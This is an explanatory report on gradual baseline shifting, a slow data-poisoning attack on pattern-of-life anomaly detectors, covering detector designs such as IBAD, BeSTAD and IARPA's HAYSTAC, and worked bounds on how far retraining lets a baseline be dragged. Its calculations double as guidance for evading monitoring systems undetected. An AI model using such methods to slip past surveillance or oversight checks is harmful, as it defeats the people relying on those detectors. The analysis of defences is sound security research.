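# Gradual Baseline Shifting Against Pattern-of-Life Anomaly Detection

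## Pattern-of-life surveillance and the idea of a shifted baseline

Pattern-of-life surveillance means learning how a person, group or place ordinarily behaves and watching for departures from it. Armies and intelligence services use it, among other things, to notice preparations for an attack. Gradual baseline shifting is one way a watched group might defeat it. The group changes its routine so slowly that the software, which keeps relearning what is normal, comes to treat the new routine as normal.

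In an invented example, an agency counts vehicle movements at a group's depot, where an ordinary week comes to 100 in arbitrary units. A model averages the previous month's weekly counts and raises an alarm when a new week is more than 20 units above that average, so the alarm threshold starts at 120. The group then increases its weekly traffic by 5 units each month, and the agency retrains the model monthly by recalculating the average. By the sixth month, weekly traffic is 125, which would have raised an alarm in the first month. It no longer does, because it is only 5 units above the fifth month's average of 120. A one-week surge to 138 would also pass, because the threshold has risen to 140.

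The group's *pattern of life* is its regular movements, timings and contacts, as the agency infers them from surveillance data. This example reduces it to one number a week, but real systems use far more. The *baseline* is the model's current description of normal behaviour, which was 100 at first and 120 by the sixth month. The *threshold* is how far an observation can be from the baseline before it raises an alarm. It stayed at 20 units throughout, so an auditor who checked only the threshold would find nothing wrong. The *training window* is the stretch of past data from which the model computes the baseline, in this case one month.

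An alarm raised because a wedding made the depot busy for a week is a *false alarm*. If the extra traffic in the sixth month is carrying ammunition and the model raises no alarm, that is a *missed detection*. The rise from 100 to 125 is *concept drift*, the standard term for change over time in the data a model must judge. The term applies whatever the cause, whether the group is preparing an attack or has started trading furniture.

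False alarms are common even in simple tests, and people disagree about what deserves an alarm. For UDRC's *Context-driven Behaviour Monitoring & Anomaly Detection*, a British defence research project, researchers at Heriot-Watt University recorded 766 trips by one person over seven months. At the setting they chose, the route-checking part of their detector wrongly flagged about one in seven ordinary trips. They also asked ten people to pick out odd vehicle tracks in aerial footage of an air base and its surroundings. All ten agreed on only 13 tracks, and only two people picked the track that an expert had marked as the known anomaly. In the seven-month data, a route counted as odd if the traveller thought they took it less than once in six months, so under that definition an odd route becomes normal if someone takes it often enough.

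### Why agencies retrain the model at all

The agency could have kept the first month's average as a *fixed reference*, a baseline from an earlier period that nobody updates. Traffic in the sixth month would then have raised an alarm, because it was 25 units above that average. But harmless routines also change, with harvests, holidays and new jobs. A model can learn to allow for harvests and holidays because they follow the calendar, but it cannot predict when someone will change jobs. Without retraining, it would raise an alarm over the new commute every day.

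Conflict makes this worse, and it is where the agency most wants the model to work. *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) announced a programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to model normal human movement. It noted that civil unrest changes the daily pattern of life as people put health and basic needs ahead of work and recreation. A whole district then departs from its old baseline at once, and a model last updated in peacetime would flag nearly everyone there.

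Official guidance therefore favours updating. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with American and allied partners, describes the decay of a model as its input data change as "natural and expected" and advises operators to update their models regularly. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, a US military account of a method for combining many kinds of intelligence around places and events, lists defining a "new normal" among the possible uses of patterns of life for analysts. A baseline shift would exploit an agency's retraining, even though retraining is good practice.

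### Shifting, evasion, flooding and conditioning

Several other kinds of deception resemble baseline shifting, and the defences against them differ. The usual technical distinction is between attacks during a model's training and attacks during its use. In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, *poisoning* happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the training data. *Evasion* happens after training, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input so that the model classifies something harmful as normal.

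Baseline shifting is a form of poisoning called a *frog-boiling attack*, after the folk tale about the frog in slowly heated water. The poisoning proceeds in steps so small that the model classifies each one as normal. A group at the depot that relied on evasion would keep its preparations under 120 units and leave the baseline near 100, so it would have only the room left by its past routine. Shifting creates more room but requires months of extra activity in full view. A shift can happen only if the model is retrained, so the defender's retraining schedule matters against shifting but not against pure evasion.

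False data can serve either purpose. In 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for decoy cellphones whose signals would imitate the lives of AI-generated people (Military Times, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones*, 2026). According to the solicitation, adversaries use phone data to learn daily routines, spot the deviations that precede a VIP visit or a mission, and map sensitive sites from clusters of phones or periods of inactivity. Decoys that kept up an ordinary-looking routine while the real one changed would be a form of evasion, because they would keep the baseline the same and hide the departure from it.

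A sudden flood of false data is cruder than a slow shift. If thousands of fictitious movements appeared at the depot in one week, the model would raise alarms at everything or, after retraining, settle on a baseline that matched no real activity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks of this sort as causing so many false alarms and missed detections that the system becomes effectively unusable. The defender would know that the model had failed, whereas a model that has been shifted slowly still appears to work.

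Some current advice can help slow poisoning go unnoticed. NSA recommends using speed to distinguish poisoning from drift, since gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. A frog-boiling attack is gradual by design, so this test will almost always point to drift. The test is reasonable for ordinary intrusions, and NSA describes it only in terms of likelihood.

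*Conditioning* works on people. Suppose the group had raised its traffic to 130 every few weeks from the beginning, and nothing had followed each time. The model would have correctly raised an alarm every time. The analysts would have investigated the first few, glanced at the next few, and eventually stopped treating the alarms as warnings. After a surprise attack, the log would be full of dismissed alarms if the group had used conditioning, but nearly empty if it had successfully shifted the baseline.

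One campaign could do both. Suppose that in the third month at the depot, when the alarm line stands at 125, an unusually busy week reaches 128 and sets off the alarm. An analyst looks, sees only lorries, and marks the week as harmless. The analyst now remembers one more pointless alarm. If weeks marked harmless go into the training data, the next baseline also rises a little faster than it otherwise would, which makes the next alarm less likely. Huang and colleagues point to a similar coupling in email filters, where the filter's mistakes influence which messages a user notices and hence what the filter learns from next.

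The two effects also work against each other, because alarms can only condition analysts if they occur, and a good shift produces few. But analysts also see the images themselves, and someone who looks at the depot every week can get used to fuller car parks even if the model raises no alarms.

### What the attack needs

The depot case depends on four conditions that an agency could have changed: the model learns from the group's own behaviour, it takes in new data without an independent check, it drops old data, and the analysts take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

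The first is the choice of comparison. An *own-history baseline* comes only from the past behaviour of the person or group being judged. *BeSTAD* (2025), a research framework for mobility data, uses this approach to look for deviations from each individual's historical patterns. It helps avoid flagging someone like a night nurse, whose movements are regular but differ from most people's. The drawback is that the suspect's own behaviour sets the standard. A *pooled baseline* comes from many people, most of them unconnected with the watched group. If the agency averaged fifty similar depots, a rise of 25 units at one of them would move the baseline by only half a unit. The pooled baseline would also be less precise, since depots differ for many innocent reasons.

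An independent check uses evidence from outside the traffic, such as a known contract or a human source, to explain why the traffic rose. Removing flagged weeks before retraining does not count. Huang and colleagues did this in their tests, and the gradual poisoning still worked because the detector had not flagged the small steps. Many retraining schemes have no outside evidence. For example, *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) presents a way to trigger retraining, using only the incoming data, whenever those data change enough to degrade a model. This suits radio links because they do not change their behavior deliberately.

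Designers know that a self-updating model can absorb anomalies it should report. The detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) switches normal patterns on and off as they appear and fade, and checks how often an unfamiliar pattern occurs nearby in time before treating it as real drift. This check is meant to keep anomalies that recur occasionally out of the baseline, but a rise that persists week after week would probably look like genuine drift on a frequency test.

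The gap at the depot stayed at 5 units indefinitely because the model dropped old data. If the model had averaged every month since the beginning, the gap would have widened as the traffic rose, and the alarm would have come in the ninth month. Huang and colleagues report that keeping all past data makes a model much harder to shift, but also less and less able to adapt to harmless change. The third condition is therefore a matter of degree, and an agency cannot remove it without losing some of that ability to adapt.

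The last condition is how much analysts rely on the model. A missing alarm matters little if they review the depot on a schedule whether or not the model has flagged it, but if they have so many sites that they check only the flagged ones, they will miss whatever the model misses. Defense One (2025) describes a similar concern in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, which warned that commanders can become dependent on technology. The remedy there was to train officers with deception scenarios, so that they practise spotting and overriding bad advice from a machine. Such training is less suited to missed alarms, because the officer receives no advice to overrule.

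### The public evidence

Computer-security researchers have carried out frog-boiling attacks in experiments on network detectors and similar systems, so the mechanism is not in doubt. Drift can also escape notice without an attacker. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports that drift below a certain strength was never detected in its simulated agents. In similar military cases from 1942 to 1973, armies made their preparations look routine, though the observers they deceived were human.

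A deliberate attack on an intelligence model that its owners were retraining would connect these two bodies of evidence. Two web searches found no publicly documented case. This result is limited because the searches did not cover MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, or the AI Incident Database.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four real-world cases. In two of them, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 16 hours in 2016, and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network planted links in Wikipedia. The other two were demonstrations by researchers, who poisoned web-scale datasets drawn from Wikipedia and an image collection, and corrupted data for a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin. None of the four involved surveillance,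 so they don't establish Hershkovitz's claim for pattern-of-life models.

DARPA's *SABER*, a US military research programme that attacks battlefield AI to test it, is based on the premise that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks remain largely unknown. The programme covers autonomous ground and aerial vehicles, so its premise applies only indirectly to intelligence analysis. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA article that there is no well-developed capability to assess deployed battlefield systems for these weaknesses. Mark Ginsberg, writing about language models in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered poisoning in its own systems.

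Military officers are clearly thinking about data poisoning, but proposals are easier to find than cases of its use. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, recommends that the United States secretly corrupt the data behind adversaries' reconnaissance and targeting models. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, suggests deceiving the algorithms that sort flights into normal behaviour and outliers, so that they sort them wrongly. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps master's paper, compares evasion with poisoning as tools of military deception and tests both on simulated data.

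The lack of a public case is weak evidence in either direction. An agency that discovered such an attack would have good reason to classify it, and the target of a successful attack might never notice. Hershkovitz notes that failures in poisoned military forecasting models look like "natural drift", and a shifted baseline would look much the same. It may also be that nobody has tried, because evasion and conditioning are older methods and don't require guessing how often the other side retrains its software.

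## How detectors learn a routine from movement and communications data

A phone that reports its position every five minutes produces about two thousand coordinates a week. Software usually condenses these into stops, trips and activities before a detector learns from them. Each step discards information, and a slow change of routine leaves a different trace at each one.

### From coordinates to a described day

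Learning a routine from movement data starts with finding the places where someone stops. For *IBAD* (2026), Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi extracted stops from Geolife, a collection of GPS tracks that Microsoft researchers gathered between 2007 and 2012, mostly in Beijing. Their software recorded a stop wherever someone stayed within 200 metres for at least 30 minutes, which left out shorter halts and any movement inside the 200-metre circle. They also dropped people with too little data, leaving 70 people and 18,739 stops. Cut-offs like these can make a gradual change look sudden. If someone's visits to a new place slowly get longer, the place doesn't appear in the data until one visit reaches 30 minutes, when it is recorded as a complete stop.

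The next step is to guess what the person was doing at each stop. Azarijoo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to label each stop with one of 18 activities, such as home, work, shopping or exercise. They gave the model a list of nearby buildings and businesses and a summary of the person's five most visited places, including the usual times and lengths of those visits. They instructed it to treat long, regular daytime stays at non-residential sites as work by default.

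The label therefore depends partly on habit. Suppose a man begins spending an occasional afternoon at a warehouse. The first visits might count as errands, but once they are long and regular, the same rule would probably turn them into work. The anomaly detector further along would then receive an ordinary working day. The label also discards the address, so a move from one warehouse to another disappears if both count as work. (IBAD's main description leaves coordinates out of the detector altogether, though its technical appendix lists a component that encodes them.)

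*BeSTAD* keeps more of the geography. For each stop, its software counts map features of 13 kinds, such as buildings, water and transport links, within 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres. Two warehouses on the same industrial estate still have almost identical counts, but the counts would change if a person's routine moved gradually from an office district to an industrial one.

Software reduces communications data in a similar way. A call record typically gives the two numbers, the time, the duration and perhaps the nearest mast, but not what anyone said. From a month of records, software can list a person's regular contacts and count the calls to each. A weekly total discards the timing of the calls, so ten calls spread over a week look the same as ten in one night. A slow change might raise the total a little each month, or replace old contacts with new ones while the total stayed the same. A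 model of volume alone would register only the rise.

Software that handles people one at a time also loses information about who was with whom. *CoBAD* (2025) presents a detector that models many people's movements jointly. Azarijoo and colleagues describe it as a way to identify unexpected meetings and abnormal absences, which would not show up in any one person's record.

### From a described day to an alarm

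IBAD starts building its model of normal behavior by pooling everyone's days. It divides each day into 96 quarter-hour slots with one activity in each, and fills any slot without a record with "home", so missing data looks the same as time at home. It then finds recurring daily templates using a text-analysis method that identifies topics in a set of documents, treating each day as a document and each combination of time and activity as a word. Azarijoo and colleagues set the number of templates at six. In data from a 2017 US travel survey, the templates included a nine-to-five working day, a student's day, a late shift and a day at home. IBAD then describes each day with six percentages, one for each template, and drops the details of individual stops.

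A second part of the model predicts a day's percentages from the same person's earlier days. The anomaly score is the gap between the prediction and what happened, according to a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the predicted share of each template and *o* is the observed share, then

score = Σ *o* × ln(*o* / *p*), summed over the templates.

If a detector uses three templates (work, leisure and home) and predicts a day split 70%, 25% and 5% among them, an actual split of 60%, 30% and 10% scores about 0.03. A split of 10%, 20% and 70% scores about 1.6, roughly fifty times as much. Each small step of a slow shift would therefore score very little.

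The score triggers an alarm only if it crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. An analyst is no more alerted to a day that scores just below the threshold than to an ordinary day. People raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. The simulated Tokyo data in *CoBAD* contain 3.47 million events, of which 2,595 are anomalies. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary events would raise nearly 35,000 false alarms, or about thirteen for every real anomaly, even if it found every anomaly. An agency with few analysts would want a higher threshold, which would let more small changes go unflagged.

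The last step, retraining, discards the old routine as older data leave the training window. But IBAD's baseline can also move between retrainings. According to the equations, the prediction for each day draws on all of the person's earlier days, including those since the last retraining, so an agency could not freeze the baseline simply by cancelling retraining. Azarijoo and colleagues present this updating as a strength, because the model can cope with someone who moves house and resumes a similar life in a new place.

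### Own-history and pooled baselines

Like the night nurse, a baker who leaves home at three every morning is normal by a baseline built from the baker's own history but odd by one pooled across the whole town. If the baker left at eight one day, both results would reverse.

Now suppose the baker's departure drifts from three to eight over a year. If the agency keeps updating an own-history baseline, that baseline shifts along with the departure time. The pooled baseline hardly moves, but it still raises no alarm at the end, because the baker's routine has moved closer to everyone else's. A pooled baseline is better suited to detecting someone who slowly leaves the common pattern.

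BeSTAD and IBAD both combine pooled data with the individual's own. BeSTAD sorts everyone's trips into six clusters, such as commuting or shopping, then builds a profile of each person from their own trips. IBAD draws its six templates from everyone's data but bases its predictions on each person's own history. Both models use the pooled data to tell kinds of trip or day apart, and the person's own data to determine which are normal for that person. A few people who changed slowly would barely affect the clusters or templates, but they would affect their own profiles, which the score depends on.

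Azarijoo and colleagues also tried templates that the people under observation could not have influenced, applying the six from the US survey to the Beijing data. The model still did better than chance at spotting a day that belonged to somebody else, but slightly worse than chance at spotting a person's own day in the wrong place. Templates from an outside population can therefore fit the observed population badly, even though they are safe from tampering.

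### What the tests of BeSTAD and IBAD measured

BeSTAD's personal profile records how a person's trips divide among the six clusters, which cluster is most common, which tends to follow which, how varied the trips are and how many there are. The score is a weighted sum of six changes between an earlier period and a later one. The change in the overall mix has the largest weight, 0.25, and the appearance of clusters the person never used before has a weight of 0.20. This second component would be fragile under retraining, because a cluster stops being new as soon as one of its trips enters the earlier period. The framework also trains only on normal trips, which assumes that someone already knows the past was normal.

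The test used *NUMOSIM* (2024), a dataset of invented Los Angeles residents whose movements come from generative models trained on travel surveys. It includes a small number of deliberately inserted anomalies, some one-off visits and others lasting shifts in the timing of visits. On a sample of 6,000 residents, BeSTAD achieved an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.586 for an earlier method. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous person scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tuned the weights on NUMOSIM, which may have inflated the result.

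Average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms, was only 0.0096. Very roughly, an analyst working down BeSTAD's list would find one labelled anomaly for every hundred people. *BeSTAD* attributes the low score partly to real changes of routine that the dataset does not label as anomalies. That is a fair explanation, but an agency would still have to investigate the other 99 people in each hundred.

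Azarijoo and colleagues tested IBAD on NUMOSIM and on Geolife. Neither dataset had labels for genuinely unusual days, so they made some by splicing. They replaced one day in a person's record with a day from someone else, or with one of the person's own days from a different context, such as a weekend day in place of a weekday. They ran BeSTAD and seven other methods on the same task, including isolation forest, a general-purpose method from 2008. The AUROC results for three of them were:

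| Method | Los Angeles (simulated), another person's day | Los Angeles (simulated), own day moved | Beijing (real), another person's day | Beijing (real), own day moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBAD | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Isolation forest | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| BeSTAD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

BeSTAD did no better than chance on the simulated data, but this does not necessarily contradict its own paper, because BeSTAD compares whole periods and one altered day in four weeks hardly changes a profile. The test suits IBAD, which works day by day and measures exactly the template percentages that the splices alter, but IBAD only tied with isolation forest in simulated Los Angeles. In the real data, all three methods were worse at finding one of a person's own days out of place than a day from somebody else. That data contains the only real movements in either paper's anomaly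 tests, and with 70 people and many missing days, it is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a whole city.

Neither paper tests continual retraining. BeSTAD compares one past period with one later period, and IBAD uses a single split between training and test data. The splicing test also left out the smallest changes, because Azarijoo and colleagues accepted a substitute day only if its template percentages differed from the original's by a set minimum. *BeSTAD* does describe gradual change as worth catching, and gives the example of a commuter whose routes slowly move towards a new region. Its design might well catch that commuter if the earlier period stays fixed, because the differences would add up, but they would not add up if the agency kept moving that period forward.

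### HAYSTAC: hiding and finding in a simulated population

IARPA funded BeSTAD, and two of its authors work at Novateur Research Solutions, a contractor on the agency's HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization) programme. The programme's main technical problem is that nobody has a large set of real movements in which the anomalies are already known. Azarijoo and colleagues spliced days together for the same reason, and *CoBAD* gives this lack of data as the most important reason for testing on simulated people.

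IARPA's HAYSTAC programme runs a contest in which teams first simulate the background life of a city. Some teams then insert particular activities into the simulation, and others try to separate these from the background. The organisers know what was inserted, so they can score both sides. According to the programme page, *HAYSTAC*, the eventual goals are to identify 80% of anomalous activity and to generate normal activity that is only 10% detectable. IARPA links the second goal to privacy, reasoning that people whose movements are normal should be able to expect it.

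The two goals cannot both hold for the same trajectories and the same detectors. A team could meet both only if it found most of what its rivals had hidden and they found little of what it had hidden. Meeting both would therefore show which team was ahead, but not how well its detector would work on real people.

HAYSTAC has shrunk since it began. The solicitation notice, SAM Daily's *A--DOI-BAA-HAYSTAC-FY22-01* (2022), gave planned dates of October 2022 to March 2026. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, named eight lead contractors in *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), including Raytheon, L3Harris and Leidos. Only Deloitte Consulting and Novateur remain in IARPA's June fact sheet, *HAYSTAC* (2025). IARPA gives no reason there, but research programmes with several phases often drop contractors.

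The programme page now describes 44 months of work in phases of 18, 18 and 8 months. That work would have ended around June 2026 if counted from the planned start, or would end in January 2027 if counted from the announcement in May 2023. IARPA does not say on the page whether the work has finished, and it reports no scores against either goal.

### The 2024 government test

One set of trial results is public because a team on the hiding side published it. Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues (2024), in *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction*, entered 113 artificial trajectories in a test that the government's evaluators ran on their own systems. The evaluators mixed these into two months of newly simulated movements in Knoxville, Singapore, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The team had not seen this data beforehand and was not told what other synthetic movements the evaluators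 had added. Nine machine-learning detectors, each from a government contractor, then searched the four simulated cities for anomalies.

The measure was the probability of detection, the share of all anomalies that a detector correctly identified. In most cases it was below the government's standard of 0.40. Each detector ran at the setting that best balanced finding anomalies against raising false alarms. Several detectors came from teams that had also built the simulations, and these detectors seemed to have an advantage.

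The detectors generally failed to identify the artificial people as anomalous overall, but many did much better at picking out individual points along the routes. Bavikadi and colleagues think this was because a procedure separate from their route planning had filled in the points between major junctions. An agency could respond by raising an alarm at any odd point, but ordinary people's records contain odd points too, and the paper reports no false-alarm rates for the trial.

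It is hard to tell how good the trajectories are. A probability of 0.40 is four times IARPA's eventual goal of 10%. Bavikadi and colleagues also concede that their method ignored the time of day, and that a detector that considered it would readily find their trajectories. If so, many of the nine detectors were missing something fairly basic, and the low figures reflect the detectors' weakness as well as the quality of the imitation.

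The team tested evasion by producing movements to fit a baseline drawn from the simulated history. The reported design did not have the detectors learn from the artificial trajectories and then judge later ones by a changed standard. The result is relevant to baseline shifting mainly because it makes shifting look less necessary, since a group whose preparations already fit the existing baseline has no reason to spend months moving it.

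### What officials have said about deployed systems

US officials have said openly that they want software to learn normal behaviour and find departures from it. In its budget for the 2013 fiscal year, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, described research on using massive data sets to identify "normal and abnormal behaviors", according to a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The agency's Sentient programme has a similar aim, to "catalog normal patterns and detect anomalous behaviors", according to a declassified outline (NRO, 2019), which describes Sentient as a research and development environment for demonstrating new techniques.

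The U.S. Navy has come closer to describing everyday use. The commander of Task Force 59, its unit for drones and AI in the Middle East, told Marine Technology News that AI would help show "what's outside of the normal pattern of life" at sea. At that point, AI was still the "final piece" of the system. George Wikoff, as commander of the U.S. 5th Fleet, later said in the present tense, in remarks the Navy published, that AI lets the fleet compare new data with existing data and "identify abnormalities".

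These statements do not specify whether a model retrains automatically, how long its training window is, whether anyone checks new data before the model learns from them, or whether the baselines are pooled or own-history. NSA's advice to update models regularly shows what the US government considers good practice, but it is not evidence of how Sentient or the 5th Fleet's software works. It is unclear from the public record whether a slow shift is possible in these systems.

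## How far retraining can drag a baseline

For some simple detectors that retrain on what they observe, researchers have calculated limits on how far a slow shift could move the baseline. These limits depend mainly on how quickly old data loses influence on the model and how much of the new data comes from the watched group.

### A moving average

The depot's model threw away its old baseline every month. A gentler method blends each new observation into the existing baseline:

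*b*(*t*) = (1 − λ) × *b*(*t* − 1) + λ × *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the behaviour observed in period *t*, *b*(*t*) is the baseline after the model has learned from it, and λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the new baseline is nine parts old baseline and one part new observation. With λ = 1, the baseline would simply equal the latest observation, as it did in the depot's model.

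The detector compares each observation with the baseline from the period before, so an alarm depends on the gap *g*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *b*(*t* − 1). Suppose behaviour rises by the same amount, δ (delta), every period. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and the next rise adds δ to it:

*g*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ) × *g*(*t*) + δ

The gap stops growing when the update closes as much as the rise adds, that is, when λ*g* = δ, or *g* = δ/λ. If behaviour starts at the baseline, the gap rises toward this value and never exceeds it.

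For example, suppose there is no random variation and λ = 0.1. Let δ = 0.2 and the threshold be 3, both measured in standard deviations of the group's original behaviour. The gap can then never exceed 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is below the threshold.

| Period | Behaviour | Baseline from the period before | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
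| 40 | 8.0 | 6.03 | 1.97 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

After 60 periods, behaviour is 12 standard deviations from where it began, four times the threshold, but the detector has raised no alarm. A detector with a fixed reference would have raised one in period 16.

This detector limits how fast someone can shift the baseline undetected, but not how far. With a threshold of *k*, it misses any steady rise of up to λ*k* per period, which is 0.3 here. An agency could halve that rate by halving λ, but the model would then take longer to adapt to harmless changes. If a new job moved someone's routine by 6 units overnight, the model would raise alarms for 7 periods with λ = 0.1 and for 14 with λ = 0.05.

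The worked case makes the attack look easier than it would be, because real behaviour doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose behaviour is normally distributed around the rising line, with its usual standard deviation of 1. A gap of 2 then puts the line only 1 unit below the threshold, and about one observation in six crosses it. Over the 60 periods the detector would raise about seven alarms, compared with an average of 0.2 for a group that had not changed. But an analyst might not see how serious the alarms were. By the end, each would show behaviour slightly more than 3 units above a baseline of about 10, but not that the baseline had started at zero.

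### The centroid detector

Most detectors track more than one measurement. If a model records a person's daily hours at work, distance travelled and number of calls, each day is a point in three-dimensional space. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied one of the simplest ways to judge such points. The detector calculates the mean of its training data, called the centroid, and draws a sphere of fixed radius *r* around it. It raises an alarm only when a new point falls outside the sphere.

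The detector then updates the centroid only with points it has accepted, whereas the moving average above learned from every observation, including those that set off alarms. A sudden surge therefore never enters the baseline, however often it recurs. The new job that caused 7 alarms under the moving average would cause one every day until someone intervened. But as in Huang and colleagues' tests, such a rule doesn't stop gradual poisoning.

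Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. They also point out that a radius the model adjusted automatically would be another target for poisoning.

In their analysis, an attacker wants the detector to accept a particular target point that now lies outside the sphere. The attacker can add data but cannot change or delete any, and knows both the algorithm and the centroid's current position. The best single step is to place a point on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centroid to the target. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point further in would move the centroid less.

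Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the *relative displacement*, *D*:

*D* = (**c** − **c**₀) · **a** / *r*

In this formula, **c**₀ is the original centroid, **c** is the current one, and **a** is the unit vector pointing from the original centroid towards the target. The dot product keeps only the movement in that direction, so *D* is how far the centroid has moved towards the target, measured in radii.

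The sphere already extends one radius from its centroid, so an attacker whose target lies *d* radii from the original centroid needs to displace the centroid by *D* = *d* − 1 radii. A target 3 radii away requires a displacement of 2 radii.

### Unlimited and limited memory

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the first analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Nelson and Joseph assumed that the model never forgets. When a model that holds *m* points takes in another at distance *r* from their mean, the mean moves by *r*/(*m* + 1). If the model starts with *n* innocent points, the attacker's first point moves the centroid by 1/(*n* + 1) radii, the next by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points the total is

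*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

The logarithm comes from replacing the sum with the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*, which is slightly larger. Rearranged, the result gives the least number of points that an attacker needs:

*i* ≥ *n* × (e^*D* − 1)

The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially because each one added becomes part of the mass that later points have to move. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same bound.

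Kloft and Laskov then asked what happens if the model's memory is limited. In their main version, the model always gives the centroid the weight of *n* points. Whenever it accepts a new point, it removes one point's worth of the current average:

**c**(new) = **c** + (**x** − **c**)/*n*

This is the moving average again, with λ = 1/*n*. A point on the edge of the sphere always moves the centroid by *r*/*n*, whether it is the attacker's first or five hundredth, so

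*D* = *i*/*n*

The table compares the two for a model that starts with 100 innocent points.

| Displacement needed (*D*) | Attacker's points, unlimited memory | Attacker's points, limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 172 | 100 |
| 2 | about 639 | 200 |
| 3 | about 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | about 14,741 | 500 |

Doubling the length of the model's memory, *n*, doubles the attacker's work, but it also doubles the time the model takes to learn a harmless new routine.

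The result varies somewhat with the rule for removing old data. If the model removes a random point each time, the average displacement is still *i*/*n*. Removing the oldest point, which is closer to how an ordinary training window works, makes the attacker's task easier, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two cases as much the same. The oldest points are furthest behind the moving centroid, so removing them also pushes it forward. With *n* = 100, and assuming the innocent points leave in no particular order, the attacker reaches *D* = 2 after about 117 points instead of 200 in a step-by-step calculation. In the long run the centroid moves about twice as fast as *i*/*n*.

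A more promising rule would be to remove the old point most similar to the new one, so that the attacker's points mostly replace each other. When Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 training points and up to 100 dimensions, the displacement still grew linearly. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory over the range they tested, but with many dimensions it was faster than *i*/*n*.

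These calculations assume that the model updates after every observation. Barreno and colleagues describe an additional limit for agencies that retrain in batches. Each round of retraining accepts only points inside the current sphere, so the centroid can move at most one radius per round, however much data the attacker supplies. At the depot, where the threshold was 20 units and retraining was monthly, the baseline could not have risen by more than 20 units a month. A model retrained four times a year could move at most 4 radii in that year. If the model has unlimited memory, finishing in fewer rounds also requires the attacker to supply more points in total.

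### When other people supply some of the data

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Now suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν (nu), and otherwise from innocent people whose behaviour still averages out at the original centroid. The attacker's points each pull the centroid forward by 1/*n* of a radius. An innocent point pulls it back, on average, by *D*/*n*, since the original centroid is now *D* radii behind. The expected change per observation is therefore

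[ν − (1 − ν) × *D*] / *n*

This is positive at first, when *D* is small, but it shrinks as the centroid moves and the innocent points pull harder. It reaches zero when

*D* = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement can approach this value but never exceed it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centroid by about 0.05 radii, one who supplies 20% by 0.25, and one who supplies half by 1. Adding innocent data lowers the limit. The limit does not depend on the memory size *n*, although a longer memory slows the attack.

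Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with ν = 5% and a memory of 100,000 points. Over half a million observations, the centroid followed the predicted curve closely and levelled off near 0.05. Chance matters more when the memory is short. With 100 points and the same ν, their formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.07 radii, which is larger than the limit on the average displacement. An attacker might then reach a target just outside the sphere by luck.

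The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every innocent point, but as the sphere moves, some innocent points on the far side fall outside it and raise false alarms. Retraining then excludes these points, so they no longer pull the centroid back, and the innocent points still accepted tend to be closer to the target. If enough innocent points are rejected, the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. The detector tracks its false-alarm rate, and if the rate passes a limit α (alpha), it discards the shifted centroid and returns to a safe earlier state. Under this rule, and if innocent behaviour is symmetrical around the original centroid along the line of attack, the expected displacement is at most

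[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

When α is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula.

| Attacker's share of the data | Limit on *D*, α = 0 | α = 1% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
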